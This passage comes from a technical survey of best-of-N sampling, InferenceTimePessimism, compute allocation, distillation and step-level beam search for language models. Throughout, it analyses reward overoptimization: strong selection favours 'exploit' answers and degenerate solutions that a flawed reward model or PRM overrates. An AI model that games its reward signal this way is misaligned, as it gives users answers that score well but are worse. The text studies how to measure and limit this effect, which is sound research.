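$$\pi(y)\cdot\mathrm{relu}\!\left(\frac{r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right), \qquad \mathrm{relu}(z)=\max(z,0),$$

where $r(y)$ is the proxy reward and $\lambda$ is a cutoff that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Answers with scores below the cutoff get no probability. Above it, the weight rises in a straight line with the score, not exponentially as in the tilted policy. This distribution gives the highest average proxy reward after subtracting $\beta$ times the chi-squared divergence, which penalizes large increases in an answer's probability more heavily than KL divergence does.

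The algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw N answers and score them.
2. Find the $\lambda$ for which the average of $\mathrm{relu}((r_i-\lambda)/\beta)$ over the pool is 1. Sorting the scores makes this quick.
3. Give each answer the weight $w_i = \mathrm{relu}((r_i-\lambda)/\beta)$, and compute the largest weight that any answer could have, $M = (R-\lambda)/\beta$.
4. Go through a second set of N answers one at a time, accept each with probability $w_i/M$, and return the first one accepted. If the algorithm accepts none, it returns one more draw from the reference policy.

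In theory the second set is new, but the experiments reused the first to save computation. If no answer was accepted, they returned the best-of-N winner.

For example, take four answers with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0, with $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$. The cutoff is 0.4 because the weights are then 0, 0, 1 and 3, which average 1. $M$ is 3, so the algorithm always accepts an answer that scores 1.0, accepts one that scores 0.6 a third of the time, and rejects the others. If the second set is a long series with these four scores in equal proportions, three quarters of the returned answers score 1.0 and one quarter score 0.6. With $\beta = 0.4$, the cutoff falls to 0.15 and any of the four answers can be accepted.

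No answer's probability can rise by more than a factor of about $M$, even with unlimited candidates. In the example with three types of answers, where scores run from 0 to 2, the ideal distribution for $\beta = 0.15$ contains 99% good answers and 1% exploits. $M$ is about 10, so the algorithm needs about ten draws on average to accept one. The result isn't very sensitive to $\beta$, since even $\beta = 0.01$ gives 90% good answers. By contrast, rejection sampling from an exponentially tilted policy can need on the order of $e^{R/\beta}$ draws. For $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that is about 22,000, compared with about 10 for $R/\beta$.

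The guarantee for InferenceTimePessimism is that its regret is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2} + \beta C + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta},$$

once N is larger than roughly $R/\beta$. With $\beta = \varepsilon/\sqrt{C}$, all three terms are equal, and the total matches the unavoidable loss up to a constant. In the numerical example, $\beta$ would be 0.0025, the required N roughly 400, and the three terms 0.04 each. Increasing N further doesn't weaken this guarantee. However, the best $\beta$ depends on $C$ and $\varepsilon$, which a developer normally doesn't know.

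### The experiment with OASST

Huang and colleagues tested InferenceTimePessimism with the OASST reward model on GSM8K, drawing about 20,000 answers per problem from several small generators. As N grew, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell, while its average proxy reward kept rising. With a tuned $\beta$, InferenceTimePessimism became steadily more accurate, and its average proxy reward leveled off.

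The next table gives the percentage change in the generator Phi-3-Mini's GSM8K accuracy, compared with a single answer, for four reward models and up to 8,192 candidates. The margins of error are about one point.

| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-N | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.61 | 0.87 |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | 4.10 | 5.61 |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | 12.12 | 12.03 |
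| Armo-RM | 7 billion | 13.12 | 12.44 |

With OASST, the algorithm prevented a loss but hardly improved on sampling a single answer. With the two larger reward models, it had no advantage on this benchmark. Replacing OASST with a better reward model helped far more than replacing best-of-N with InferenceTimePessimism. The comparison also favors InferenceTimePessimism, since it used the best $\beta$ for each case while best-of-N used a fixed, very large N. According to Yu and colleagues, the algorithm struggles to outperform best-of-N when N is well chosen, because it penalizes all unusual answers alike, including good ones.

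Huang and colleagues give a theoretical reason for the small differences. Besides $C$, which is an average, they define a uniform coverage coefficient, the largest value of $\pi^*(y)/\pi(y)$ for any answer. If N is close to this coefficient, best-of-N achieves nearly the best possible dependence on $\varepsilon$. When answers are either right or wrong, the ideal policy raises every right answer's probability by the same factor, so the two coefficients are equal and a tuned best-of-N is close to optimal. With graded rewards, the coefficients can differ greatly. For example, suppose one in a thousand answers drawn from $\pi^*$ is 1,000 times as likely under $\pi^*$ as under the reference policy, and the rest are about equally likely under both. The average coefficient is then only about 2, but the uniform one is 1,000.

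### The case for best-of-N

Sriraman and Block, answering a paper that Block co-wrote, reach a more favorable conclusion because they measure success and error differently. They measure success by the win rate against the reference policy, and regret is the difference between the win rates of $\pi^*$ and the selection rule. They measure the reward model's pairwise error $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$, which is the probability that the proxy and the true reward disagree about which of two random answers is better. A pair counts as half a disagreement if only one of them rates it a tie.

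They argue that these measures are closer to practice. Developers train reward models on comparisons, and best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. Doubling every score changes the squared error but not the selected answer or the pairwise error. It is also unclear whether a true numerical reward exists when people only compare answers.

In their analysis, the regret of best-of-N is at most a constant times

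$$N\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}\log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}) + E_M(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi), \qquad M = \frac{N}{\log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{pw}})}.$$

The second term is the part of $\pi^*$'s probability that exceeds $M$ times the reference policy's. It shrinks as N grows, since a larger pool can approximate $\pi^*$ more closely. Sriraman and Block also prove that every selection rule has nearly this much regret on some problems, even when its selection strength is ideal. So no rule can have a much better worst-case guarantee than best-of-N with a well-chosen N.

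The first term grows in proportion to N, so a large N still leads to overoptimization. In the example with three types of answers, the pairwise error is 0.13%, but at N = 1,000, $N\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ is 1.3, and the bound no longer guarantees anything because a win rate can't fall by more than 1.

A much simpler remedy than rejection sampling is to draw N candidates, keep the top fraction $1/M$ by score, and return one of these at random. With N = 1,600 and M = 16, the rule picks at random from the top 100. This raises an answer's probability by a factor of about $M$ at most, however large N is. The guarantee is the same as before with $M$ in place of N, apart from the logarithm and an extra loss of order $1/N$ from the finite pool.

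In the example with three types of answers and unlimited candidates, choosing at random from the top sixteenth returns a good answer 98.4% of the time, and choosing from the top 30% returns one 99.7% of the time. The rule works well here because the rarest answers are bad. If the rare 0.1% were excellent instead, with a quality of 2, the top 30% would have an average quality of only 1.003, while best-of-5,000 would reach 1.99. These two situations cannot be distinguished using the scores alone.

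### Which analysis applies

The two papers' theorems are consistent, since each holds under its own assumptions. Huang and colleagues' worst cases rely on rare, badly misjudged answers, which affect the average reward much more than the win rate. Sriraman and Block prove that Huang and colleagues' algorithm can have a much lower win rate than their own simple rule. They also prove that a small pairwise error does not guarantee a good average reward, so neither analysis can replace the other.

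Win rate is a reasonable goal for a chat assistant whose mistakes are mostly minor, and Sriraman and Block's result supports a tuned best-of-N in that case. It is a poor goal for an agent that can delete files, because if one in a thousand of its selected actions destroys a user's work, eliminating those actions raises the win rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. The average reward can reflect the full damage, so Huang and colleagues' analysis is more relevant to such an agent. For problems with right or wrong answers, the choice of measure matters little, and a well-chosen N is close to optimal in both analyses.

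Sriraman and Block's paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show how often their rule beats best-of-N with real reward models. They expect best-of-N to remain the usual choice when a developer can tune N. Their rule is more attractive when one system must handle pools of very different sizes, because the developer can tune $M$ once and let N vary with the available computation. Both $M$ and $\beta$ still need tuning, because setting either one to select too strongly will favor exploits.

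## How many candidates to draw, and how to reduce the cost

Each candidate takes computation to write and score, and each additional one helps less, so at some point another isn't worth the computation even with a perfect scorer. Nakano and colleagues compared drawing more samples with using a larger model at a fixed amount of computation. Some best-of-N sampling was generally efficient, but beyond a certain N it was better to use a larger model. With an imperfect scorer, a large N can also lead to overoptimization.

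A developer can't choose N from the proxy score alone, because the winner's average score never falls as N grows, even if the scorer is useless. If a scorer gave every answer a random number from a normal distribution, the winner of best-of-64 would on average score 2.34 standard deviations above the mean, but it would be no better than a single draw. Choosing N requires some measure of the true reward, such as human ratings, an answer key or a stronger scorer that wasn't used in the selection.

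### Measuring every N from one pool

Nakano and colleagues estimate best-of-$n$ performance for every $n$ from 1 to 64 using only 64 answers per prompt. For each $n$, they consider every possible subset of $n$ answers from the pool, find the answer with the highest proxy score in each subset, and average the true rewards of these winners. Drawing a new pool for each $n$ would take 2,080 answers per prompt.

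They don't have to list the subsets. Rank the $N$ answers in the pool from 1 for the lowest proxy score to $N$ for the highest. The answer at rank $i$ wins a subset only if the other $n-1$ members all rank below it, so the estimate is

$$\sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\, R_i,$$

where $R_i$ is the true reward of the answer at rank $i$. Like the pass@k estimator, it is correct on average. The table applies it to the four summaries of the job-offer post from the first section.

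| Rank by proxy score | True quality | Weight, n = 1 | Weight, n = 2 | Weight, n = 3 | Weight, n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1/4 | 2/6 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1/4 | 3/6 | 3/4 | 1 |
| **Estimated true quality** | | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| **Estimated proxy score** | | 0.65 | 1.37 | 1.73 | 1.90 |

True quality peaks at $n=3$ while the proxy score keeps rising. The estimate for $n=4$ comes from a single answer, so in practice the developer should use a pool much larger than the largest $n$ of interest and average over many prompts.

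Nakano and colleagues took $R_i$ from a second reward model, which they trained on separate comparisons. Its estimates predicted human preferences well up to $n=64$. The researchers expected the estimates to be too optimistic for much larger $n$, because the answers selected would eventually be ones that the second model overrates too.

### Estimating from one label per prompt

The pool estimator needs a true reward for every answer in the pool, but a company that runs an assistant often has much less, perhaps one user rating for the answer each user saw. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, from October 2026, shows how to evaluate best-of-N with such data. The method needs extra answers to each prompt, but no ratings for them and no access to the model's token probabilities.

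It uses the ratio from the section on the distribution of answers: best-of-N multiplies the rated answer's probability by about $w = N F^{N-1}$, where $F$ is the fraction of the model's answers that score no higher. The extra answers are there to estimate $F$. For $N=4$, a rated answer that outscores 90% of the others has a weight of 2.9, and one in the middle has a weight of 0.5. The estimate for one prompt is then

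$$\hat v_N + w\,(y - \hat\mu),$$

where $y$ is the user's rating, $\hat\mu$ is a prediction of that rating, and $\hat v_N$ is the average predicted rating of the best-of-N winner. The developer averages this over all prompts. If the predictions are 0.1 too high everywhere, the second term averages −0.1 and cancels the error, so a poor predictor doesn't bias the result.

The paper tested the method on GSM8K with three small generators. It stored 512 answers per problem but gave the estimator a correctness label for only one of them. The method then chose N from the powers of 2 up to 256, either by taking the highest estimate or by a cautious rule. The cautious rule takes the N with the highest lower confidence bound on its improvement over a single answer, or N = 1 if no bound is above zero. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to a single answer, in percentage points, with OASST,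 the weak reward model from the previous section, as the scorer.

| Generator | Always N = 256 | N with the highest estimate | Cautious rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 4.23 | 4.51 | 3.98 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.51 | −0.09 | −0.05 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | −1.50 | −0.82 | −0.19 |

For Qwen the best N was 1, so any selection with OASST made results worse, even though the selected candidate's score kept rising as N grew. Choosing the N with the highest estimate still gave a harmful N in 73% of the repeated runs, compared with 14% for the cautious rule. With a better reward model, from the Skywork family, selection helped all three generators. Choosing the highest estimate then improved results by 22.9, 15.1 and 2.9 points, and the cautious rule improved them by slightly less.

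The method is imprecise at large N. At N = 256, nearly all the weight falls on the few prompts where the rated answer happened to be near the top. The 3,973 ratings then had an effective sample size of about 25, and the 95% confidence intervals were 13 to 36 points wide, far too wide to detect a loss of 1.5 points. In all six combinations of generator and scorer, picking the N with the highest average predicted rating, without the correction, gave higher average accuracy than picking the N with the highest corrected estimate. But the uncorrected approach relied on a predictor fitted to the same kind of problem. In a synthetic test with a badly wrong predictor, it typically led to N = 256, and in every run the chosen N did worse than a single answer.

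A developer with an answer key should therefore label the whole pool and use the pool estimator. A developer with only a log of ratings should test a narrow range of N, because extending the range to N = 512 roughly doubled the cautious rule's rate of harmful choices for Llama and Qwen in the paper.

### Solving for the turning point

Khalaf and colleagues propose an algorithm called HedgeTune that looks for the best N directly. It needs the proxy and true scores of a sample of answers, which a developer collects once, for example from a large reward model that is too expensive for everyday use. HedgeTune converts each proxy score to a rank $u$ between 0 and 1, then solves

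$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1+N\ln u)\,u^{N-1}\,du = 0,$$

where $r(u)$ is the average true reward at rank $u$. The left side is the rate at which the winner's true reward changes with N, so it is zero at a peak. Suppose that answers between the 50th and 95th percentiles by proxy score are good and all others are bad. The winner is good with probability $0.95^N - 0.5^N$, and the solution is 4.06. HedgeTune would round this to N = 4, which returns a good answer 75% of the time. Best-of-64 would do so only 4% of the time.

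The left side is also zero at a trough. The algorithm relies on the theorem that the true reward has at most one turning point, but the example in the section on overoptimization has two. The pool estimator gives the whole curve from the same labels, so it is the safer choice for ordinary best-of-N.

HedgeTune is more useful for settings that aren't whole numbers, such as the temperature of soft best-of-N. In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues made the proxy wrong only for the top 5% of 60,000 answers to a prompt. With about 50 candidates or more, soft best-of-N at a tuned temperature had a true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-N. They also tune best-of-Poisson, a variant that draws one candidate plus a random number of extra ones, set by a Poisson distribution, so the average N can be any number above 1. If scores are spread evenly, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats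 of the smallest possible for the same average score.

### Spending more on some prompts than on others

Using the same N for every prompt wastes computation, because some prompts need many more candidates than others. In *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024) used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to look for the best temperature and N for each MATH problem. When a low temperature was best, a small N worked about as well as a large one. Problems that needed a high temperature usually needed a large N too.

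*ABoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025) gives an example with two prompts and a budget of 50 draws. Each draw has a 95% chance of solving the easy prompt and a 5% chance of solving the hard one. With 25 draws each, the model almost certainly solves the easy prompt and has a 72% chance of solving the hard one, so the expected number of prompts solved is 1.72. If the model instead draws 10 answers to each prompt and spends the other 30 on whichever is still unsolved, the hard prompt gets up to 40 draws and the expected number rises to 1.87. An even split would need 80 draws to match that.

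A reward model's scores have no known maximum, so there is no clear point at which a prompt is "solved". Raman and colleagues' algorithm instead estimates what further draws would add:

1. Draw the same number of answers to every prompt in a batch and score them.
2. Estimate each prompt's score distribution by placing a small bell curve around each observed score and averaging the curves.
3. Simulate further draws from these distributions to estimate how much each additional answer would raise the best score.
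4. Assign the remaining draws one at a time, each to the prompt with the largest expected gain.

Assigning draws greedily is optimal if the estimates are right, because each additional draw for a prompt adds less than the one before.

The expected gain from more draws depends on the spread of the scores, not their average. Suppose two prompts have normally distributed scores with standard deviations of 0.2 and 1. After 16 draws each, another 16 would raise the expected best score by 0.06 for the first prompt and 0.30 for the second. A hard prompt whose answers all get similarly low scores therefore gets few extra draws, which saves computation if the model can't solve it. But if the model would succeed in 2 of 1,024 attempts, the first draws will probably all fail, and the algorithm will stop drawing on a problem that more draws could solve.

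Raman and colleagues tested the algorithm with four language models and three reward models, on batches of five prompts with an average budget of 120 draws per prompt. In the typical batch, it beat an even split of the same budget 54% to 62% of the time, depending on the models, where 50% would mean no advantage. It also remained competitive with even splits of budgets 20% larger. The gain is modest partly because the algorithm split three quarters of the budget evenly in step 1. The gain grew with batch size up to 20 prompts, the largest size tested.

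The algorithm compares score gains across prompts, but reward models are trained only on comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so a gain of 0.3 on one prompt may reflect a smaller improvement than a gain of 0.1 on another. A wide spread of scores can also come from noise in the scorer, in which case the algorithm draws the most candidates for the prompts where selection is least reliable.

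### Stopping when the next answer isn't worth its cost

With a single prompt, a system can't shift computation to other prompts, but it can save some with the threshold rule described earlier, which stops at the first answer that scores high enough. If the best answer so far is at percentile $u$ among the model's possible answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, one more draw raises this percentile by $(1-u)^2/2$ on average. If a draw is worth making only when this average gain is more than 0.005, the system should stop when it has an answer in the top 10%. That takes 10 draws on average, and the answer's average percentile is 0.95. Best-of-N needs 19 draws to reach the same average, so the threshold rule saves 47% of the draws. The largest possible saving by this measure is about half.

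A real system must estimate where the top 10% begins. *BEACON* (2025) updates a statistical model of the prompt's scores as answers arrive. It stops early when the scores are consistent and continues when they vary. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) also replaces the fixed N with a stopping rule. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) draws small batches and can stop once the best answer passes a threshold.

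Pausing after each answer to decide whether to generate another makes the user wait, since ten answers generated one at a time take much longer than nineteen generated at once. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, from November 2026, therefore allows at most two batches. After the first, the system compares the expected improvement from a second batch with the computation and waiting time it would require. If the first batch was slow, the second probably will be too, so the system accepts a lower-scoring answer instead of continuing.

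The next table shows the percentage by which this reduced the total cost, compared with best-of-40 at the same average score. The price of waiting is the number of generations counted as equal to one second of waiting. The third column is for a version that assumes an average waiting time instead of using the measured one.

| How a batch's waiting time depends on its size | Price of one second | Saving with average time | Saving with measured time |
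|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 0 | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| Not at all | 10 | −0.3% | 0.5% |
| Half of it is proportional to size | 10 | −0.5% | 2.6% |
| Half of it is proportional to size | 100 | −0.1% | 2.6% |
| Fully proportional to size | 10 | 10.3% | 14.0% |
| Fully proportional to size | 100 | 9.9% | 28.2% |

The method saves almost nothing if a server can generate all the answers in parallel. It saves the most when the server is so full that larger batches take proportionally longer. When waiting time was not penalized, knowing each prompt's score distribution exactly would have raised the saving from 10.1% to 25%, so better estimates could still help.

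The scores in this test came from 24 combinations of real generators, reward models and datasets, but the waiting times were simulated. The simulated times varied widely, and the first batch's time predicted the second's as well as possible, which favors the method, so the saving on a real server may be smaller. Raman and colleagues' algorithm would save nothing here, because with one prompt it always uses the whole budget and takes two batches to do so.

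All these rules are meant to reduce the compute needed to reach a high proxy score, so they don't prevent overoptimization. A developer still needs to cap the number of draws, based on measurements of the true reward.

### Rejecting answers before they are finished

Another way to save computation is to stop generating weak candidates before they are finished. Speculative rejection, a method from 2024, scores partial answers, predicts their final scores and drops the ones that look worst. Suppose a model starts 64 answers that would each be 800 tokens long. If the system drops half of them after 200 tokens and half of the rest after 400, the model generates 25,600 tokens instead of 51,200, and the final choice is among 16 finished answers.

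Early rejection can discard the eventual winner if it starts badly. A solution may begin with a failed approach that is corrected later, or an essay may have a dull opening and a good argument. How often this happens depends on how well early scores predict final ones. If both are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, the answer with the highest final score among 64 survives the first cut about 91% of the time, compared with about 77% at a correlation of 0.3. Ordinary reward models are trained on finished answers, so their scores for partial answers may predict final scores poorly. Before using early rejection, a developer can generate every answer in full for a few hundred pools and count how many winners would have been dropped.

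Early rejection saves little on short answers. Like the stopping rules, it does not correct the scorer's errors, and it may add a bias toward answers that begin confidently.

### Training a model to imitate the winners

A developer can also use best-of-N only during training, by fine-tuning the model on the winning answers, as the first section described. Raman and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 as an example of using best-of-N to produce training data. With 100,000 training prompts and N = 16, the model writes 1.6 million answers. Each later user prompt then needs one answer instead of 16, so the 15 answers saved per prompt add up to 1.6 million after about 107,000 prompts.

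Fine-tuning on winners is one way to make a model's distribution match that of best-of-N. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, compare it with a second way. KL divergence isn't symmetric, so there are two versions to minimize:

$$D(\pi_N\,\|\,\pi_\theta) \quad\text{and}\quad D(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_N),$$

where $\pi_N$ is the best-of-N distribution and $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training. Fine-tuning on winners minimizes the first, which is large if the model rarely writes something that best-of-N often returns. A model that can't copy the target exactly therefore spreads its probability widely and also writes some poor answers. The second is large if the model often writes something that best-of-N rarely returns. The model can keep it low by writing only one kind of good answer, so it may lose most of its variety.

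BOND minimizes a weighted sum of the forward and backward KL divergences between the model and the best-of-N distribution. Sessa and colleagues tested it on news summaries with N = 8. Weighting the two equally brought the model close to best-of-N on both divergences and raised the summaries' score ranks about as much as minimizing the backward divergence alone. Fine-tuning only on the best-of-N winners, which minimizes the forward divergence, raised the ranks significantly less.

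BOND imitates a large N by repeating the distillation with a small one. Best-of-2 applied to the output of best-of-2 is the same as best-of-4, so if each round copied its target perfectly, ten rounds would reach best-of-1,024. *Faster WIND* (2024) aims to speed up this kind of repeated distillation. Every round doubles the effective N, so the developer has to check the true reward between rounds to avoid training past its peak.

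Even a perfect copy of best-of-N has less variety than the original model, because best-of-16, for example, makes all but the top 17% of answers rarer. The copy also learns the reward model's errors. In the earlier example where 0.1% of the answers are exploits, best-of-16 and a perfect copy of it both return an exploit 1.6% of the time. Running best-of-16 on the copy with the same reward model is equivalent to running best-of-256 on the original model, and it raises the share of exploits to 23%. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that BOND is less prone to such errors than standard reinforcement learning because it uses only the ranks of the scores, though ordinary best-of-N also uses only ranks and still overoptimizes.

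### Training a model to supply better candidates

Chow and colleagues keep best-of-N and train the model to do well under it. Like max@k training, their method rewards one answer from a group, but a fallible verifier chooses which one. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes that this differs from distillation because the model learns to supply candidates for selection instead of learning to replace the selection step.

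For tasks with right and wrong answers, let $p$ be the probability that one attempt fails. When the verifier makes no mistakes, a correct selected answer counts in training with a weight of

$$g(p) = \frac{N p^{N-1}}{1-p^N}.$$

At N = 32, the weight is about 85 for a problem the model solves 1% of the time, 1.3 for one it solves 10% of the time, and practically zero for one it solves half the time. Training therefore concentrates on hard problems, because best-of-32 already solves the others.

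This kind of training raised the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model's best-of-32 accuracy on MATH from 26.8% to 30.8% and its coverage with 32 candidates from 60.0% to 67.0%. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, coverage with 16 candidates rose from 61.6% to 67.1%. The pools contained more varied answers, whereas distillation makes answers more alike. But on MATH, when the pool contained a right answer, the system still returned a wrong one more than half the time, so the verifier remained the larger problem.

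The method can also make a model less vulnerable to a verifier's errors if the developer knows the true reward during training. The verifier picks the winning answer, but the true reward determines whether training makes that answer more or less likely. If the verifier picks an exploit, the model learns to write it less often. The true reward has to come from an answer key or tests that are more reliable than the verifier, so this is hard to apply to essays or advice. If the verifier's own score serves as the reward, the model learns the verifier's errors, as it does in distillation.

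With this kind of training, unlike distillation, the system still has to draw N answers for each user's prompt, but it can reach a given accuracy with a smaller N. The N in use should stay close to the N in training, because a model that learned to vary its answers for best-of-32 may do worse than an ordinarily trained one when it draws only one answer.

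## Beam search over reasoning steps

Early rejection saves computation by dropping weak candidates partway through generation. Step-level beam search also drops weak candidates, but it uses the saved computation to sample new continuations of the best ones, so the pool stays the same size from round to round.

### From word sequences to reasoning steps

Classical beam search extends several word sequences one token at a time and keeps the ones with the highest total probability under the language model. For example, a translation might begin with word A, which has a probability of 0.6, or word B, which has a probability of 0.4. The most likely word after A has a probability of 0.4, and the most likely word after B has a probability of 0.9. A model that always takes the most likely next word starts with A and produces a sequence with a probability of 0.24. A search that keeps both beginnings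 finds the sequence that starts with B, which has a probability of 0.36.

Step-level search extends each candidate by a whole reasoning step, usually a line or a paragraph, and ranks candidates by a verifier's score. Unlike probability, such a score can be low for a mistake that the model is confident about. The two scores can also work together. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version that ranks a partial solution $s_1,\dots,s_d$ by

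$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log \pi(s_i\mid s_{<i}) + \lambda\,V(s_1,\dots,s_d),$$

where $V$ is the verifier's score and $\lambda$ is its weight. With $\lambda=0$, only probability counts. Most of the experiments below rank by the verifier's score alone.

### The algorithm

Let K be the number of candidates in each round and b the number that the search keeps.

1. Draw K first steps from the model.
2. Score each partial solution.
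3. Keep the b with the highest scores.
4. Draw K/b next steps from each of these, which gives K partial solutions again.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the solutions are complete or the search reaches a limit on rounds.
6. Choose among the finished solutions, either by the highest score or by a vote weighted by the scores.

The table shows two rounds with K = 8 and b = 2 for the question "How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5?" The scores are invented.

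| First steps | Score | Second steps | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. There are 33 multiples of 3 | 0.80 | A1. There are 20 multiples of 5, so the answer is 53 | 0.06 |
| B. There are 20 multiples of 5 | 0.78 | A2. There are 20 multiples of 5, and 6 numbers are multiples of both | 0.95 |
| C. Count the numbers divisible by neither | 0.71 | A3. There are 20 multiples of 5 | 0.84 |
| D. There are 6 multiples of 15 | 0.74 | A4. There are 21 multiples of 5 | 0.08 |
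| E. List the numbers: 3, 5, 6, 9, 10 and so on | 0.62 | B1. There are 33 multiples of 3, so the answer is 53 | 0.06 |
| F. There are 34 multiples of 3 | 0.15 | B2. There are 33 multiples of 3 | 0.82 |
| G. These numbers are the multiples of 15 | 0.04 | B3. There are 30 multiples of 3 | 0.07 |
| H. We have to count numbers up to 100 | 0.66 | B4. Multiples of 5 end in 0 or 5 | 0.70 |

The first round keeps A and B, and the model writes four continuations of each. The second round keeps A2 and A3. B2 contains the same facts as A3 but scores 0.02 lower, so every remaining solution begins with step A. In the third round, most continuations of A2 should reach 33 + 20 − 6 = 47, the correct answer.

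The search generates eight steps per round, or about as much text in total as best-of-8. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) points out that best-of-N is a special case of this search. If b = K, each partial solution gets one continuation and the search discards nothing until the end. If b = 1, the search keeps only the best step in each round.

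Papers use "beam width" for different quantities. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) use it for the number of continuations per kept solution, K/b, while in *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use it for the number of solutions kept, b. With 64 candidates per round, a width of 4 keeps 16 solutions under the first definition and 4 under the second. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) define it as K but report a width of 4 for budgets of up to 256, so the reported width cannot be K.

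### What a step's score should mean

A step score can measure either whether the work so far is correct or the partial solution's value, which is how likely the model is to reach the right answer from there. In the example, step H is correct but makes no progress, so its correctness score is perfect but its value is no higher than that of a solution with no steps. Step F is wrong, but its value isn't zero, because the model may correct the mistake later.

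Value guides search better than correctness does. The average value of the next steps a model might sample equals the value of the partial solution so far. Choosing the highest-value step from several samples can therefore only help, provided the values are accurate. Suppose a partial solution has a value of 0.4, and half of its next steps have a value of 0.7 and half 0.1. The best of four sampled steps has an expected value of 0.66. If all the steps are correct, they get the same correctness score, and choosing by that score leaves the expected value at 0.4.

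Value also depends on the model. A clever first step may have a high value for a strong model but a low one for a weak model that can't finish the solution from there.

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) estimated value without human labels. They cut a solution off after a given step, had a completer model finish it N times, and checked the final answers of these completions, called rollouts. The "soft" estimate is the fraction of rollouts that are right, and the "hard" estimate is 1 if any rollout is right and 0 otherwise. Using eight rollouts per step, they labeled about 440,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems, then trained PRMs on the hard estimates.

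To check the labels, they annotated 160 steps by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer, the hard labels were right 86% of the time at N = 4 and less often at larger N. This decline makes sense because more rollouts give the completer more chances to recover from a wrong step. If each rollout has a 10% chance of recovering, the hard label marks the wrong step as good 34% of the time with four rollouts and 57% with eight. The soft estimate averages 10% in both cases. Choosing hard or soft labels made little difference to the finished verifier.

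When a 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model generated 256 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, selecting among them with the Math-Shepherd PRM solved 47.0% of the problems, compared with 45.3% for an outcome reward model and 45.4% for majority voting. On MATH, the PRM also outperformed one trained on the human labels in PRM800K. Wang, Li and colleagues attribute this to their dataset being four times as large and to the PRM800K solutions coming from GPT-4, whose solutions differ from those of the open models being scored.

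Rollouts from every step take a lot of computation. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces this by using binary search to find only the first wrong step. The method draws rollouts from the middle of the solution. If none reaches the right answer, the first mistake is probably in the first half, so the search continues there. Otherwise it moves to the second half. A 16-step solution needs rollouts from about 4 places instead of 16. But developers who find the first wrong step this way label every earlier step correct and every later one incorrect (*An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, 2025), so the labels record correctness instead of estimated value.

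### Search and best-of-N on the same budget

Snell and colleagues made the first thorough comparison of step-level search and best-of-N. They tested both methods on 500 MATH problems using PaLM 2-S*, a Google model that could solve a fair share of MATH problems but far from all of them.

Snell and colleagues first tried a PRM trained on PRM800K and found it easy to exploit, even with plain best-of-N. They suspected a mismatch between the GPT-4 solutions in PRM800K and those from their own model, PaLM 2, like the one Wang, Li and colleagues had described. Instead of paying for new labels, they trained a PRM on rollouts from PaLM 2, so its scores estimated that model's chance of success. The last step's score rated whole solutions better than the product or minimum of all the step scores, as expected from a PRM that estimates value.

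They compared three methods at budgets of up to 256 generated solutions per problem:

- Best-of-N drew N full solutions.
- Beam search kept either a quarter of its candidates or about $\sqrt{N}$ of them in each round, for at most 40 rounds.
- Lookahead search extended every candidate by up to $k$ further steps at temperature 0 and used the PRM's score at the end of that extension to decide which candidates to keep.

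All three chose the final answer by a vote weighted by the PRM's scores. Looking ahead should give a better estimate of where a step leads, but it multiplies the computation by $k+1$. With $k=3$, a budget of 256 allows only 64 candidates.

At small compute budgets, beam search performed much better than best-of-N. Its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and at large budgets it often performed worse. Lookahead search generally performed worst for the same compute. Snell and colleagues attribute beam search's shrinking advantage to overoptimization, because some searches ended in degenerate solutions that the PRM scored too highly.

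The results depend strongly on problem difficulty, which the averages don't show. Snell and colleagues sampled 2,048 solutions to each problem and sorted the problems into five equal groups by how often the model succeeded. They then compared best-of-N with a beam search that generated four continuations of each partial solution it kept.

| Difficulty | Result |
|---|---|
| Levels 1 and 2 (easiest) | Beam search got worse as the budget grew, and best-of-N did not |
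| Levels 3 and 4 | Beam search was consistently better |
| Level 5 (hardest) | Neither method made much progress |

On easy problems, the model often writes a correct solution unaided and the PRM mostly scores it correctly, so stronger selection mainly amplifies the PRM's remaining errors. On harder problems, the model rarely completes a correct solution by itself, and guidance at each step makes a correct solution more likely. On the hardest problems, the model may produce almost no good steps to select.

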